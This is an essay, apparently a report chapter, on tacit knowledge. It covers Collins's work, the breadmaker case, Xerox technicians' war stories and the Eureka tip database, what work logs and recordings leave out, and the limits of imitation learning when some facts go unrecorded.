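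Collins concluded that no machine would master polimorphic actions until someone had solved what he calls the socialisation problem, which is to explain how people absorb unstated social rules. He added that further work with known methods would not be enough, because the solution needed a principle that nobody could yet foresee. He made the falsifiable prediction that a Japanese project, reportedly trying to model the abilities of a five-year-old child by 2020, would fail, though he thought a model of a full-grown cat or dog might succeed.

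*Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) questions whether a society can hold knowledge. It argues that Collins's evidence shows only that people interact, not that anything collective exists over and above them. If a custom is just the result of many people adjusting to one another, a newcomer, including a machine, needs only to see enough of their behaviour and get enough correction. The objection applies less to Collins than his vocabulary suggests, because he tells readers who dislike the idea of a collective mind to think of brains linked by speech as one large neural network.

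### The bread machine again

Nonaka and Takeuchi claimed that Matsushita's engineers had captured a master baker's skill in a machine. Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, tested the claim by making bread with and without a breadmaker and comparing the actions involved. They found that the machine mimics only a few of the baker's actions and that people supply the rest. They call it a social prosthesis because it relies on people to make up for what it cannot do, as an artificial limb relies on the living body.

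Collins later set out the comparison step by step. In the table, "fixed" stands for mimeomorphic and "varies" for polimorphic.

| Step | Master baker | With the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing recipe, size and crust | varies | user, varies |
| Coping with different ingredients and brands | varies | user, varies |
| Deciding how good the loaf must be | varies | user, varies |
| Measuring | varies | user, fixed |
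| Setting the program | not needed | user, fixed |
| Mixing and kneading | fixed | machine, fixed |
| Shaping and baking | fixed | machine, fixed |

Measuring is the most revealing step. A baker judges quantities by eye and adjusts the salt to suit the taste required, whereas the owner of a breadmaker fills a cup and levels it off. The manufacturer has persuaded users to stop judging quantities, so nobody has had to teach the machine to do it, and most users are content with the bread.

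The two sides disagree less about kneading itself than they seem to. Collins accepts that the phrase "twisting stretch" made a piece of relational knowledge explicit, and he classes kneading as an action that a machine can copy. He objects that Nonaka and Takeuchi treated this one piece as typical of all tacit knowledge. His objection seems right, since their account leaves out the choices in the first three rows.

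Mondaca (2023), in *La máquina de hacer pan*, thinks the social explanation is still incomplete. She argues that a baker relies on familiarity with his surroundings, which he represents in ways that matter for his task, and that the machine has no such representations. This is a fair description of a breadmaker that runs a fixed program, but it would be less convincing about a machine that measured the dough and adjusted its kneading to suit.

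An agent may seem to have taken over a clerk's job while the clerks still decide which invoices to give it, rescan the illegible ones and correct the odd results. Collins calls such corrections repair, and observes that people make them almost without noticing. A company that counts only finished invoices will credit the agent with the clerks' work too, and may not realize the clerks were doing it until after it has reassigned them.

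### Acting well without being able to explain

An agent might also handle invoices well and give a poor account of how it does so. Whether it then knows how to do the work depends on what knowing how is. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in a 1945 lecture, and again in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), that it is different from knowing facts. His target was the idea that to act intelligently is to consult a true statement about how to act and then apply it. His argument was a regress:

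1. Suppose that an action is intelligent only if the person first considers a suitable rule.
2. Considering a rule is itself something that people do well or badly. They may choose an irrelevant rule, or misjudge how it applies.
3. To do it well, a person would first have to consider a rule about considering rules, and before that another one.
4. Nobody could ever begin. People do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

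Duguid's objection that every codebook needs another codebook has the same form. For Ryle, knowing how to do something means being able to do it well in varied circumstances and to notice and correct mistakes, which is different from being able to recite the rules.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that the regress never starts. It depends on the premises that doing anything requires knowing how to do it and that using knowledge of a fact requires a separate act of considering that fact. The first premise is plausible only for intentional actions, since nobody needs know-how to digest a meal. The second is plausible only if considering a fact need not be an intentional action, since someone who opens a door uses her knowledge that turning the handle will open it without stopping to tell herself so. If considering a fact is not an intentional action, it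 requires no know-how, and no further rule is needed.

On their own account, knowing how to ride a bicycle means knowing that a certain way of riding is a way for oneself to ride. The rider must also think of that way practically, as she does when she is on the bicycle, and not merely recognise it in a diagram. This makes knowing how a kind of knowing that something is the case. A person can therefore know how to do something without being able to do it, like the ski instructor in their example who knows how to perform a stunt but cannot do it herself. Some critics reply that thinking of a way of riding "practically" is just having the ability to ride that way.

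Neither view requires an agent to explain itself. A follower of Ryle would give it unfamiliar invoices and see whether it handles them sensibly and catches its own errors. A follower of Stanley and Williamson would ask whether it has the right method and has it for good reason, because a lucky guess is not knowledge. Testing that also takes varied cases, and the agent's practical grasp of the method may be impossible to put into words. Both views also give reason not to treat a fluent explanation as proof of know-how, since someone can describe a procedure correctly and still be unable to carry it out. An auditor may still need an explanation for the audit.

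### What language models learned from text

When Collins wrote his book, spell-checkers and speech transcribers made mistakes that no person would make, and he used those mistakes to show what machines lacked. Language models can now read his scrambled paragraph, write a letter of condolence and a complaint to a landlord in suitably different tones, and usually tell from the context when a misspelling is deliberate. They learned this from text, and from further training towards answers that people preferred, rather than from rules someone gave them. They have acquired a good deal of polimorphic competence, at least in writing, without having lived in a society.

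Part of Collins's theory makes this less surprising. He held that people can absorb collective knowledge through language alone, without taking part in the activities it describes. He cites Oliver Sacks's patient Madeleine, who was born blind and could not use her hands but became eloquent and literate through speech and books. Collins himself spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists and passed a test that required him to answer questions as one of them, although he had contributed nothing significant to their experiments. He thought a human brain was essential for learning this way. But if language carries so much of what a society knows, we might expect a system trained on enormous amounts of language to pick up some of that knowledge.

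Collins's arguments about the lookup table also apply less well to language models. A model with fixed weights preserves the language of a particular period, but Collins says much the same of a person shut away from society, who stays fluent for a while and then gradually falls behind. People wrote the text that the model learned from, but they were not maintaining a table for it or working out which rule applied to which case. Collins also describes human beings as parasites on the knowledge of their society, so depending on what other people say cannot disqualify a machine.

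In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), he predicted that no computer would become fluent in a natural language and pass a severe Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person, unless it was fully embedded in human society. He did not expect gradual improvement of existing techniques to achieve that. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, written after the release of ChatGPT, he acknowledged startling improvements in how machines handle language but maintained that learning from the internet is not socialisation. He argued that models have had no equivalent of a childhood, which is where people get their moral understanding, so they produce fabrications as fluently as facts and their makers have to correct them afterwards. But he revised the view that nobody could foresee a route, allowing that later models might acquire something equivalent if they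 became good enough at understanding speech and recognising objects.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller went further in 2020, arguing that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. When an islander facing a bear asks for help making a weapon, the octopus cannot give useful advice. This prediction about behaviour has held up poorly, because models now give workable advice about situations that are new to them. An employer can often use that advice without settling whether the models understand it.

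Collins expected some readers to object that machines lacked social understanding only because engineers had not yet taken existing methods far enough. He replied, "I think I am right—they think they are right." Neural networks were decades old by then, and much of the later progress came from better designs, more text and more computing power, which favours the critics. A defender of Collins could call one of those designs the unforeseen principle, but if any success can be credited to an unforeseen principle, his prediction can never be proved wrong.

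The prediction has therefore failed as a claim about fluency in language. The narrower claim that a machine can learn only the customs it is exposed to still holds, and an office's own customs seldom reach a model's training data. A model can word a tactful reminder to a director without knowing that nobody in the office sends that director reminders.

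## How Xerox technicians shared what the manuals left out

Photocopier technicians at Xerox knew many things their manuals left out. In the 1980s and 1990s the company tried several ways of spreading that knowledge or managing without it. It issued step-by-step procedures, developed expert systems, handed out portable radios and finally gave technicians Eureka, a database to which they contributed short written solutions called tips. The case is unusually well documented because Xerox employed anthropologists at its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). The anthropologists and the engineers who built Eureka published quite different accounts of it.

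### What the technicians did all day

Orr joined PARC in 1979 to provide technical support for a computer and a laser printer, and by 1984 he was studying service technicians. Brand writes in *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine* that Orr had learned technical work in the military and took Xerox's own training on the 1075, the copier most of his subjects serviced. He could therefore follow conversations that would have baffled most anthropologists. His fieldwork led to *Talking about Machines* (2016; first published 1996), a book about how the technicians talked about their work and how the talk helped them do it.

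Each team of technicians covered an area, and each technician was responsible for particular customers. They worked mostly alone in customers' offices and met when they could, over breakfast or where they collected parts. Orr writes that the company saw their work as "the directed rote repair of identical broken machines." According to *Design by Anecdote* (Orr and Crowfoot, 1992), technicians officially needed only to know how to read and use hand tools, because the service manual was supposed to direct everything else. The company judged their work by the number of calls they took and closed, the time they needed and the parts they used.

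The machines did not stay identical for long. Xerox had designed the 1075 for fewer than 40,000 copies a month, but some customers made six or seven times as many, and faults appeared that nobody had anticipated. Xerox sold another, smaller copier as able to print on card, but after the first month or so the feeder wore down and card began to jam, although ordinary paper still went through. Rebuilding the feeder would have fixed the problem, but the technicians did not have the time or budget to do it as often as necessary, and they had to explain this to the users.

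Orr concluded that technicians maintained a three-way relationship between the machine, its users and themselves. According to Brand, misuse caused about half of the problems they had to fix, and they had a saying, "Don't fix the machine, fix the customer." The refilled toner bottle was one such problem. Users were also the main, and sometimes the only, source of information about a fault, so technicians taught them the names of the parts. A user who said "collator" might mean the document handler, which was at the other end of the machine.

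Technicians also knew where to look when users described a fault badly. Orr watched one technician start a call by going through discarded copies and work out from them that the problem was different from the one the customer had reported. None of this appeared in the company's figures. A technician who taught an office to load paper correctly would have prevented several later calls, but the record would show only one call, how long it took and that no parts were used.

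### How a war story works

The technicians called their accounts of difficult repairs war stories. Brand reprints one that a senior technician told his colleagues about the dicorotrons, four components that control the electric fields used in copying. Put in order, with the background that the listeners already had, it runs like this:

1. On older machines, a short circuit in a dicorotron burned out a circuit board.
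2. Xerox introduced a new board that survived the short. The short now tripped a safety switch in the power supply instead, and the machine shut down.
3. When it restarted, it displayed the error code E053, which had many possible causes. The manual's procedure for E053 recommended replacing certain components and did not mention dicorotrons.
4. Now and then the machine also displayed the code F066. The procedure for that code led straight to the dicorotrons.

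The technician telling the story and a colleague had spent four hours looking for the fault. They finally kept the machine running long enough to get both codes, checked the dicorotrons and found a dead one.

He told all this in fewer than 200 words, without explaining what a dicorotron was or why the new board mattered. Orr says it would have been bad manners to waste competent colleagues' time on things they knew. But if a listener looked confused, the teller would go back and supply as much detail as necessary, so a war story has no fixed length. The teller relies on a codebook he shares with his listeners, and he can find out as he talks whether they really share it, which someone writing a manual cannot do.

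Orr and Crowfoot point out that the details of place and circumstance also support the teller's claim and limit it to the situation in which the facts are known to hold. Listeners who hear that a machine had the new board, for example, know not to expect the same symptoms on a machine with the old one. In a passage quoted in Cox's *Reproducing Knowledge* (2007), Orr remarks that information about a machine is often unreliable, and that a story has the advantage of coming from a person whose competence the listeners can judge.

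Technicians told such stories for pleasure and reputation, but they also used them during repairs. When they knew many facts about a machine but could not make sense of them, they compared the problem with similar cases. In most of the hard diagnoses Orr observed, they found the solution by reinterpreting facts they already had and then checking the new interpretation. A second technician helped by bringing another point of view and other stories.

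Technicians had good reasons to tell each other about their repairs. Competence was their only source of status among their peers, and because they worked alone, nobody would hear of a brilliant repair unless the person who made it talked about it. A team also shared responsibility for its calls, so each member gained if the others could handle more problems. Some managers, however, saw only people chatting at the company's expense. Cox reports that one of Xerox's first responses to Orr's findings was to put up posters telling staff not to waste time on war stories.

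However, the stories covered strange faults and behaviour, never routine maintenance or standard problems. They also spread slowly beyond the team, because someone had to be present to hear them.

### Why the official tools missed the hard cases

Xerox's manuals had once explained how the machines worked. After the Vietnam War ended, fewer technicians with military training were looking for jobs, and the company planned to hire less skilled people. It switched to what it called directive documentation, which led the reader through a series of tests to a part that needed replacing or adjusting. Xerox soon dropped the hiring plan, Brand writes, but kept the directive manuals.

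Engineers built the procedures by inserting faults into laboratory machines and working out tests to find them. This is a sensible way to cover the faults they expect, but it cannot cover faults that no one thought to insert. A laboratory copier also doesn't show the effects of two years in a damp office with the wrong paper. Later changes to the machine can make a correct procedure misleading, as the new circuit board did. Orr suggests that engineers know how a machine should behave and how it is statistically likely to fail, whereas technicians know how it actually behaves.

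The procedures also omitted the reasons for the tests, so technicians had little to reason from if the tests didn't find the fault. Some procedures ended with a recommendation to replace every circuit board in the machine, at enormous expense. Technicians tried to work out what each test was for, and they valued the manual's circuit diagrams because these showed how the parts were connected. As a last resort, they swapped parts until the fault disappeared, but they disliked doing this because it didn't help them understand the cause.

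Xerox had little chance to learn how often the manual failed, because technicians in France told management that they followed it. Managers equated quality with uniform service, and uniform service with following instructions, so it was risky for technicians to admit that they departed from them. One technician told a PARC researcher that he never made notes in his manual because they might suggest nonstandard work. He then took out a private sheet of solutions to difficult problems. The researcher compared this to keeping two sets of books, one for quality inspectors and one for doing the job well. Anyone who studied only the inspectors' set would have concluded that the manual was sufficient.

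PARC's first remedy was Rapper, an expert system designed to diagnose faults by reasoning about the machine. Technicians who saw it in 1991 found it ingenious but of little use, because it covered common faults that they could already recognise and fix. Orr reports much the same of the expert system that Xerox distributed on laptops in 1993. It solved the problems it was programmed for, but he and people he knew saw it solve only one real problem in the field. He allows that others may have had better results.

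The mistake was to misjudge where technicians needed help. Most faults are so familiar that an experienced technician diagnoses them almost automatically, so a tool that reproduces those diagnoses saves very little time. The hard cases take hours, but they are hard largely because the people who write manuals and programs don't know about them.

### Radios in Denver

One response was to make it easier for technicians to talk to each other. In 1991 a Xerox manager in Denver told a meeting that the technician who had recently repaired his furnace talked by portable radio during the job with colleagues who were repairing other furnaces. The people at the meeting thought radios might suit copier technicians, many of whom spent long hours driving alone between customers. Orr spent three weeks with four work groups to find out whether they wanted radios, and Xerox then issued radios to five groups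 for a trial.

After six months, the technicians were sure that the radios helped with diagnosis, coordination, spare parts, morale and training newcomers. They had insisted that managers not listen in, and the district manager had agreed. When Orr asked whether a message system would work as well, he was told that a typed message cannot convey the stress in someone's voice. Xerox wanted evidence that the radios saved money, ran its own test and found that they did. Managers then began to consider employing fewer technicians to pay for the radios, and reduced the radios' range to make them cheaper. People at the original meeting had foreseen that the company might take back any time the technicians gained.

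A story told over the radio keeps most of what makes it useful, since the listener can interrupt and the teller can adjust. But it reaches only the people listening at that moment, and the radio doesn't record it.

### The Colombus trial

After the technicians' verdict on Rapper, the PARC researchers decided that "the work community itself could become the expert system." They wanted to let technicians share the notes they already wrote in their manuals, against company rules. Xerox headquarters refused to pay for this, so Olivier Raiman, the French researcher who led the project, developed it with Xerox France, out of headquarters' sight.

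In the first test, called Colombus, 40 French technicians received laptops with 100 to 200 tips. For two months, the researchers used Xerox's usual measures to compare them with 40 matched technicians who did not have the system. The technicians with tips spent about 10% less on parts and about 10% less time on service. The groups did not differ significantly on the other measures, including unscheduled maintenance and return visits. If the technicians with tips had saved time by doing a worse job, they would probably have had more return visits.

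The trial had several weaknesses. Some technicians in the control group borrowed laptops from the others and used the tips too. If the tips worked, this would have made the measured benefit smaller than the true one. The borrowing also suggests that technicians found the tips worth having. The group given the tips also had new equipment, training and attention from researchers, which the control group officially lacked, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the tips and may have exaggerated it. With only 40 people in each group, a few unusually troublesome machines could have moved the averages. Two months was also too short to show whether anyone would keep the tips correct as the machines changed. The result was a good reason to run a larger trial, but it was weak evidence for the exact figure of 10%.

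### What went into a tip

Each tip described a problem, its cause and its solution. In one that Brand reproduces, Xerox's coated paper jams when fed from a certain tray, and the copier reports that the paper is too narrow. The paper goes in crooked because it is too flat or curls the wrong way. The solution is to load it with the curl facing down, "contrary to what we have been taught", and to show the customer how to check the curl. As a last resort, the technician can coat part of the paper path with antistatic fluid, which lasts 10,000 to 15,000 copies. The author's name, employee number and district follow, for anyone with questions.

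This tip corrects official training, explains a misleading message and gives the technician something to teach the customer. Other tips proposed changes to the machines, some using ordinary materials such as Mylar tape or white-out. The dicorotron story could also be written as a tip in a few lines. Technicians could therefore write down much of what the manuals lacked once they had somewhere to put it.

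A technician first sent a proposed tip to a local expert, and they refined it together. Reviewers for the product, who included technicians and engineers, then accepted or rejected it, removed duplicates and called in specialists to settle disputes. This made the tips more trustworthy than private notes. Technicians distrusted information from the company until colleagues had confirmed it, and colleagues had confirmed these tips before publication. The review also reduced the risk that one person's lucky fix, such as the change of toner, would spread as a general rule.

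Xerox France offered to pay for tips. The technicians helping to design the system refused because they thought payment would encourage people to submit many tips rather than good ones. They asked for tips to carry their authors' names instead, and one veteran's experience shows why. He had stopped making suggestions after he phoned in a better way to install a machine, heard nothing for six months, and then found his idea in a bulletin under the name of the person who had taken his call.

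The test of whether knowledge is worth writing down helps explain why authors' names mattered. A tip may be well worth writing for the company as a whole, but the author does the writing and other people get most of the savings. Xerox gave technicians no time off their normal work to write or review tips, so recognition was their main reward. At a meeting in Canada, technicians gave one colleague a standing ovation for his tips.

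### From Minitel to the whole company

After the trial, Xerox France gave the system to all its technicians. They reached it through Minitel, the national terminal network that many French people used before the web. The Canadian version ran on laptops that connected to a bulletin board by modem. Savings at this scale were lower than in the trial but still substantial.

| Stage | Technicians | Tips and authors | Reported savings |
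|---|---|---|---|
| Colombus trial | 40, plus 40 controls | 100 to 200 tips | about 10% of parts cost and service time |
| All of France | 1,300 | one new tip a day; about 20% had written one | more than 5% of parts and labour |
| Canada, from 1997 | 1,200 | 1,900 tips for 76 products | 5% to 8% of maintenance costs |

The figures for parts and labour in France come from KMWorld's *Eureka! Xerox discovers way to grow community knowledge*, which counted more than 250 authors there. Brand also reports that French service went from average or worse to between 5% and 20% better than the European average, depending on the product. Eureka may explain much of this improvement, but a comparison between countries cannot rule out other causes.

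In the United States, Eureka's developers wanted technicians who already used it to travel and show it to others. Xerox instead sent CD-ROMs to field managers in June 1998 and expected them to pass the discs on. Use spread slowly, mainly through technicians' recommendations to each other. The builders of TEA lasers had learned more from people than from print, and technicians apparently learned to use Eureka the same way, even though the database was meant to reduce the need for personal contact.

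By about 2000, 19,000 technicians had the system and some 15,000 used it actively, according to destinationCRM's *Xerox's Field Techs Share Tips*. Eventually it reached all 25,000. Tom Ruddy, a Xerox manager responsible for knowledge management, estimated that technicians knew the answer at once on 80% of calls, and so probably used Eureka on the other 20%. Where they used it, it saved about 5% of the time. Across all calls that makes

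*0.20 × 5% = 1%*

With a million calls a month, 1% is 120,000 calls a year. Ruddy's own estimate was 150,000, worth $6 million to $8 million. The two numbers are fairly close, so the worldwide saving was probably much closer to 1% of the work than to the 10% in the trial. This calculation may understate the saving, because researchers found that many technicians checked Eureka before leaving for a call, to decide which parts to bring. An average also hides rare large gains, such as when a cleaning tip from Montreal saved Xerox from having to replace a copier in São Paulo.

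### Orr's dissent

Orr advised the developers and then watched technicians use Eureka in Montreal and Vancouver. Almost everyone he met said it had been useful. But he saw only one technician write a tip and spoke to only one other who had submitted any, and few of the rest thought they would ever submit one. The developers considered Eureka a success, but Orr emphasised that about 80% of technicians had contributed nothing.

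He thought that he and his colleagues had misunderstood the notes in the manuals. A technician writes a note on the page where the problem came up and will see it again when another problem leads back to that page, so the page supplies most of the context. In a database, the same note needs an explanation of when it applies, and the writer has to guess what an unknown reader will know. When a technician tells a story, a colleague can ask about anything unclear, but nobody asks questions while the technician fills in a form with three fields. The technicians were used to service forms that specified what went in each box, and they had little practice writing narratives.

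Orr describes two technicians who had each solved a good problem. One had 21 years' experience and had worked as a specialist advising others. On a call with Orr, he discovered that a customer's originals were causing the copier's fault, and he wrote the tip that evening. He remarked that they would never have understood the fault without meeting the user and seeing the originals. The second technician, who had been in the job for only a few years, told Orr about his problems at length and with enthusiasm, but his voice went flat when they discussed writing them up. He supposed he should, since he might get fifty dollars for it. He was plainly able to explain what he knew, so his difficulty was with the writing or with the reason for doing it.

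Most technicians also saw nothing remarkable in the work they did every day. After ten years with a product, they knew that they did both more and less than the manual said, but they had trouble picking out anything that would be new to a stranger, partly because service work does not divide neatly into separate items.

Finally, Orr worried that the few managers who understood that technicians needed to talk to each other might now assume that Eureka had met that need. The system could then hide the informal work that most technicians still relied on. He admitted that he did not know why so few technicians wrote tips, and two contrasting technicians are too few to explain it.

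### Why both accounts can be true

Daniel Bobrow and Jack Whalen, two of the people behind Eureka, told its history as a success in *Community Knowledge Sharing in Practice* (2002). A later version, *Communal Knowledge Sharing* (Whalen and Bobrow 2011), describes the challenge as converting local know-how into forms that others in an organisation can understand and act on. By that standard, Eureka did well, even though most technicians never wrote anything for it.

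A database needs far fewer writers than readers. The French technicians consulted theirs more than twice a week on average. For 1,300 people, that is at least 135,000 consultations a year, compared with about 365 new tips, or some 370 consultations per new tip. Not every search found an answer, but contributions from one technician in five could apparently serve all the others. We can't tell from this proportion what the other four knew. Xerox lost little if their solutions resembled those already in the database, but it may have lost a great deal if they had different machines, customers or habits, and no measure of service time would have revealed that loss.

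The two sides also looked at different parts of the work. Bobrow and Whalen focused mainly on solutions that are useful wherever the same model of machine is installed, while Orr was concerned with the whole practice, including how to talk to a particular office manager and what to notice on entering the room. Brand thinks Eureka lost most of what teams knew about dealing with customers, perhaps because all the technicians worked on the same machines but each team had its own customers.

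Cox, who compared the published accounts without access to Xerox itself, argues that the story changed as people retold it. Orr had described knowledge that technicians improvised together in conversation and that was partly about customers. A business-school case study from 2000 instead described a set of validated technical entries with individual owners. Cox links this change to Xerox's interests, because the company was selling the software and had hired a public relations agency to present PARC as a source of innovation. Those interests are also a good reason to be careful with the published savings. Cox accepts that Eureka worked, but his description of it as purely technical goes too far, because the tip about coated paper includes what the technician should teach the customer.

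Tips also worked because every reader had trained on the machines, could tell whether a suggested cause was plausible and could phone the author. Authors could therefore keep tips short.

A language model could reduce one of the obstacles that Orr found. The younger technician was happy to tell his stories aloud, and a program could now turn such a conversation into a draft with a problem, a cause and a solution, and prompt him to explain anything unclear. Reviewers would still have to check the draft. The program would help less with habits that technicians did not think worth mentioning. One technician could explain to Orr why he looked in the bin for bad copies, but he did so because Orr was there and had seen him do it.

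## What a recording of work contains and what it omits

A camera can capture a habit that the worker would never think to mention. Video would have shown the technician going through discarded copies even if he had never written a tip about it, but it would not have shown which marks on the paper he relied on.

### Logs, recordings, sensors and messages

Business software often keeps an event log, which lists what happened and when. According to *Predictive Process Monitoring* (2025), a survey that compares types of log, the basic fields are the case (one instance of the process, such as a service call), the activity and the time. Many logs add details such as who did the work. The invented log below covers three calls to two copiers, all for the same fault code.

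| Call | Machine | Activity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | M17 | Fault reported | 3 March, 09:10 |
| 501 | M17 | Part B replaced | 3 March, 11:40 |
| 501 | M17 | Call closed | 3 March, 11:55 |
| 502 | M22 | Fault reported | 4 March, 10:05 |
| 502 | M22 | Part A cleaned | 4 March, 13:20 |
| 502 | M22 | Call closed | 4 March, 13:30 |
| 519 | M17 | Fault reported | 24 March, 08:45 |
| 519 | M17 | Part A cleaned | 24 March, 10:15 |
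| 519 | M17 | Call closed | 24 March, 10:25 |

A user-interaction log is much more detailed, with each event recording a single action, such as clicking a button or typing into a field. *A Reference Data Model for Process-Related User Interaction Logs* (2022) proposes a common format for these logs because every tool records actions differently. The recorder used for *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) records how far and in which direction a user scrolls, and saves a copy of each web page's structure when the page loads. It also gets the names of on-screen controls from Windows, so a program analyzing the log can identify which button someone pressed, such as "Approve", and not only where they clicked.

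A screen recording is easier to make but contains only a sequence of pictures. Reintjes, Chand and colleagues (2026) warn in *LegacyWorld* that keyboard shortcuts, typing outside the visible area and messages that appear only briefly may be hard to see or missing.

Recording physical work requires sensors. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, recorded people operating a pair of robot arms by remote control. Their system recorded, 60 times a second, images from one overhead camera and two wrist cameras, the state of the arms, and the commands sent to them. A copier's page counts and fault codes are also sensor data, though far sparser.

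Emails, chats and transcribed calls are more likely than other traces to contain reasons, because people write and talk to explain things to each other. But they rarely explain what everyone involved already knows, such as which of several similar records to use. In one of Gruenbaum and colleagues' questions about their fictional company, a field in the customer database listed the system to rely on, and Claude Fable 5.1 found it in every run. In the two questions that agents almost always failed, the only clues were that one project had stopped changing on a certain day, and that only one proposal had a price guarantee that was still valid when the customer signed.

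### Rebuilding a workflow from a log

Process mining is a family of techniques that use event logs to reconstruct and check workflows. A simple version sorts the events by case and time, then counts how often one activity directly follows another. In the invented log, "Fault reported" leads to "Part A cleaned" twice and to "Part B replaced" once, and both repairs lead to "Call closed". Drawing an arrow for each pair produces a diagram of the workflow, with a fork after the fault report. With thousands of cases, the software can also identify loops and steps that people do in either order.

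Analysts can also compare the log with the official procedure, a technique called conformance checking. If Xerox had logged every diagnostic step, its managers in France could have seen how often technicians departed from the manual.

The diagram shows that technicians do one of two things, but not how they choose. Software can search the other fields for one that predicts the choice, such as the model or the customer. That would not help here, because M17 had both repairs for the same code.

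Process mining also assumes that the log matches the work. Bartelheimer, Löhr and colleagues (2025), in *Workarounds as a Cause of Mismatches in Business Processes*, studied 13 workarounds in four organisations and identified three categories of mismatch between what people did and what the log contained. Suppose a busy nurse notes patients' temperatures on paper and types them in at the end of her shift, in the evening. If the log stores only the time of entry, the temperatures will all appear to have been taken then. An agent trained on that log could conclude that evening is the right time to take temperatures.

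Software can help find such cases. Löhr, Bartelheimer and colleagues (2024), in *Forging the LongSWORD*, build on SWORD, a method that searches event logs for patterns typical of workarounds. They note that departures from the standard process are easy to detect, but that workarounds are hard to distinguish from related behaviour. A technician who skips a test may have forgotten it, been in a hurry, or known that the test is useless on that model. The log looks the same in all three cases, and only the last is worth copying, so someone who knows the work has to judge which it was. Searching the log won't find a workaround that happens entirely outside the system, such as a clerk phoning a supplier instead of sending a form.

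### What never reaches the recorder

Suppose that on call 502 the technician opened the copier and noticed a deposit on part A. The fault code indicated that part B should be replaced, but a colleague had told her over breakfast that corrosion on A causes the same code. So she cleaned A instead and left, without knowing whether the fault would come back a month later. The log entry is only "Part A cleaned". It omits the cue she noticed, the option she rejected, her reason, the conversation she learned it from and any harm that appeared after the call.

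Better equipment could recover some of this. A camera on her head might have shown the deposit, and she could have explained her decision aloud. But people often explain too little. *ClearFairy* (2025), a paper on recording creative work, draws on earlier research that counts an explanation as complete only if it justifies the decision and describes the alternatives. Capturing enough of that reasoning automatically remains difficult.

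Without an explanation, the same actions fit many rules. *ShowTellArena* (Garg, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents understand business tasks that a person has demonstrated while talking. In one task, a clerk handles refund requests. She may approve refunds of up to £50 herself if the customer returns the item within 30 days of delivery, and she sends larger ones to the finance department. Neither limit applies if the item arrived damaged.

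A silent recording might show an employee approving a refund of £41 and sending one of £60 to finance. Her approval limit could be anywhere in between. If she then approves £74 for an item delivered six weeks ago, a viewer who does not know that it arrived cracked will probably think she has made a mistake. More examples would narrow the range, but they might never show whether she can approve a refund of exactly £50, which she could explain in one sentence.

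*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) points out that any finite set of observations is consistent with many accounts of an expert's method. Observation can still be useful, since most of those accounts may agree about ordinary cases. But they are likely to disagree about exceptions, and the recording contains few of them.

Reintjes and colleagues tested six agents on 28 tasks in Windows programs, many of them administrative, dental or clinical. The agents received either step-by-step instructions from experts or instructions that a language model had written after watching one screen recording of an expert. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly completed 22 tasks with the experts' instructions and 14 with those based on a recording. Three other agents also did clearly worse with the instructions from recordings, while the remaining two completed hardly any tasks either way.

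Each agent tried each task only once with each set of instructions, and newer models might lose less. The model may also have caused some of the loss by misreading what the recording did show. On the other hand, both sets of instructions came with the same parameters and the same example of a correct response, and Reintjes and colleagues defined the correct final state separately. An agent that had to work out the goal from the recording would have had a harder task.

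### The most a learner can recover

Imitation learning means training a program to choose the action that an expert chose in the same situation. Let *s* stand for the recorded facts, *u* for facts that the expert used but nobody recorded, and *a* for the action. The expert's behaviour is *P(a | s, u)*, the probability of each action given both kinds of fact. Someone who has only the records can recover no more than

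*P(a | s) = Σᵤ P(u | s) × P(a | s, u)*

The sum has one term for each possible state of the unrecorded facts. Each term multiplies how common that state is, given the records, by how often the expert chooses the action in that state. The total is the expert's average behaviour across all situations that look alike in the records. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) calls this policy averaging and proves that a learner trained to imitate a better-informed teacher ends up with this average.

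One Eureka tip concerned a fault of this kind, in which corrosion on one part (A) looks like the failure of another (B). Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 calls share a fault code. In 70 of them the technician should clean A, and in 30 she should replace B. An expert looks at A and always makes the right choice, but the log contains only the code. The formula then gives

*P(clean A | code) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7*

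An agent that sees only the code does best by cleaning A every time, which is right on 70% of calls. If it instead copies the average by cleaning A on a random 70% of calls, it will be right on only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Recording a million more calls would make the 70% estimate more precise but wouldn't help the agent decide what to clean on the next machine. A more capable model would face the same limit, because the code is identical in both situations.

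Now suppose that each call also comes with a photograph of part A. The photograph shows corrosion in 63 of the 70 calls where A is the cause, and never in the other 30. The agent cleans A when it sees corrosion and replaces B when it does not:

*63 + 30 = 93 correct out of 100*

The seven remaining machines have corrosion that the photograph doesn't show. The agent orders a new part B on 37 calls, including the calls for these seven machines, so about one in five of those parts would be unnecessary. One photograph per call would help such a company more than any number of additional log entries.

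### When the missing facts can be made up for

A learner does not need the unrecorded facts if, given the recorded ones, the expert's action does not depend on them. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, state this as a sufficient condition for a learner to match its teacher exactly. If corrosion on A had its own fault code, for instance, the technician might still look at the part, but her choice would follow from the code.

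Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, found a general test for cases where the learner and the expert perceive different things. The user draws a diagram of which facts influence which, including the hidden ones, and the test determines whether imitation is possible on those assumptions. Even when a task fails the test, numerical details of the expert's behaviour may sometimes make imitation possible. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) considers tasks with several actions in a row. In its examples, the learner is a driver that cannot hear other cars' horns. In one, it can use other signals instead and imitate the demonstrator perfectly. In another, it earns a reward of 0.5 whatever it does, while the demonstrator earns 1.

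These results help an employer who knows roughly what is missing. They help less with tacit knowledge, because someone has to put the hidden cause into the diagram, and the expert may not know she relies on it.

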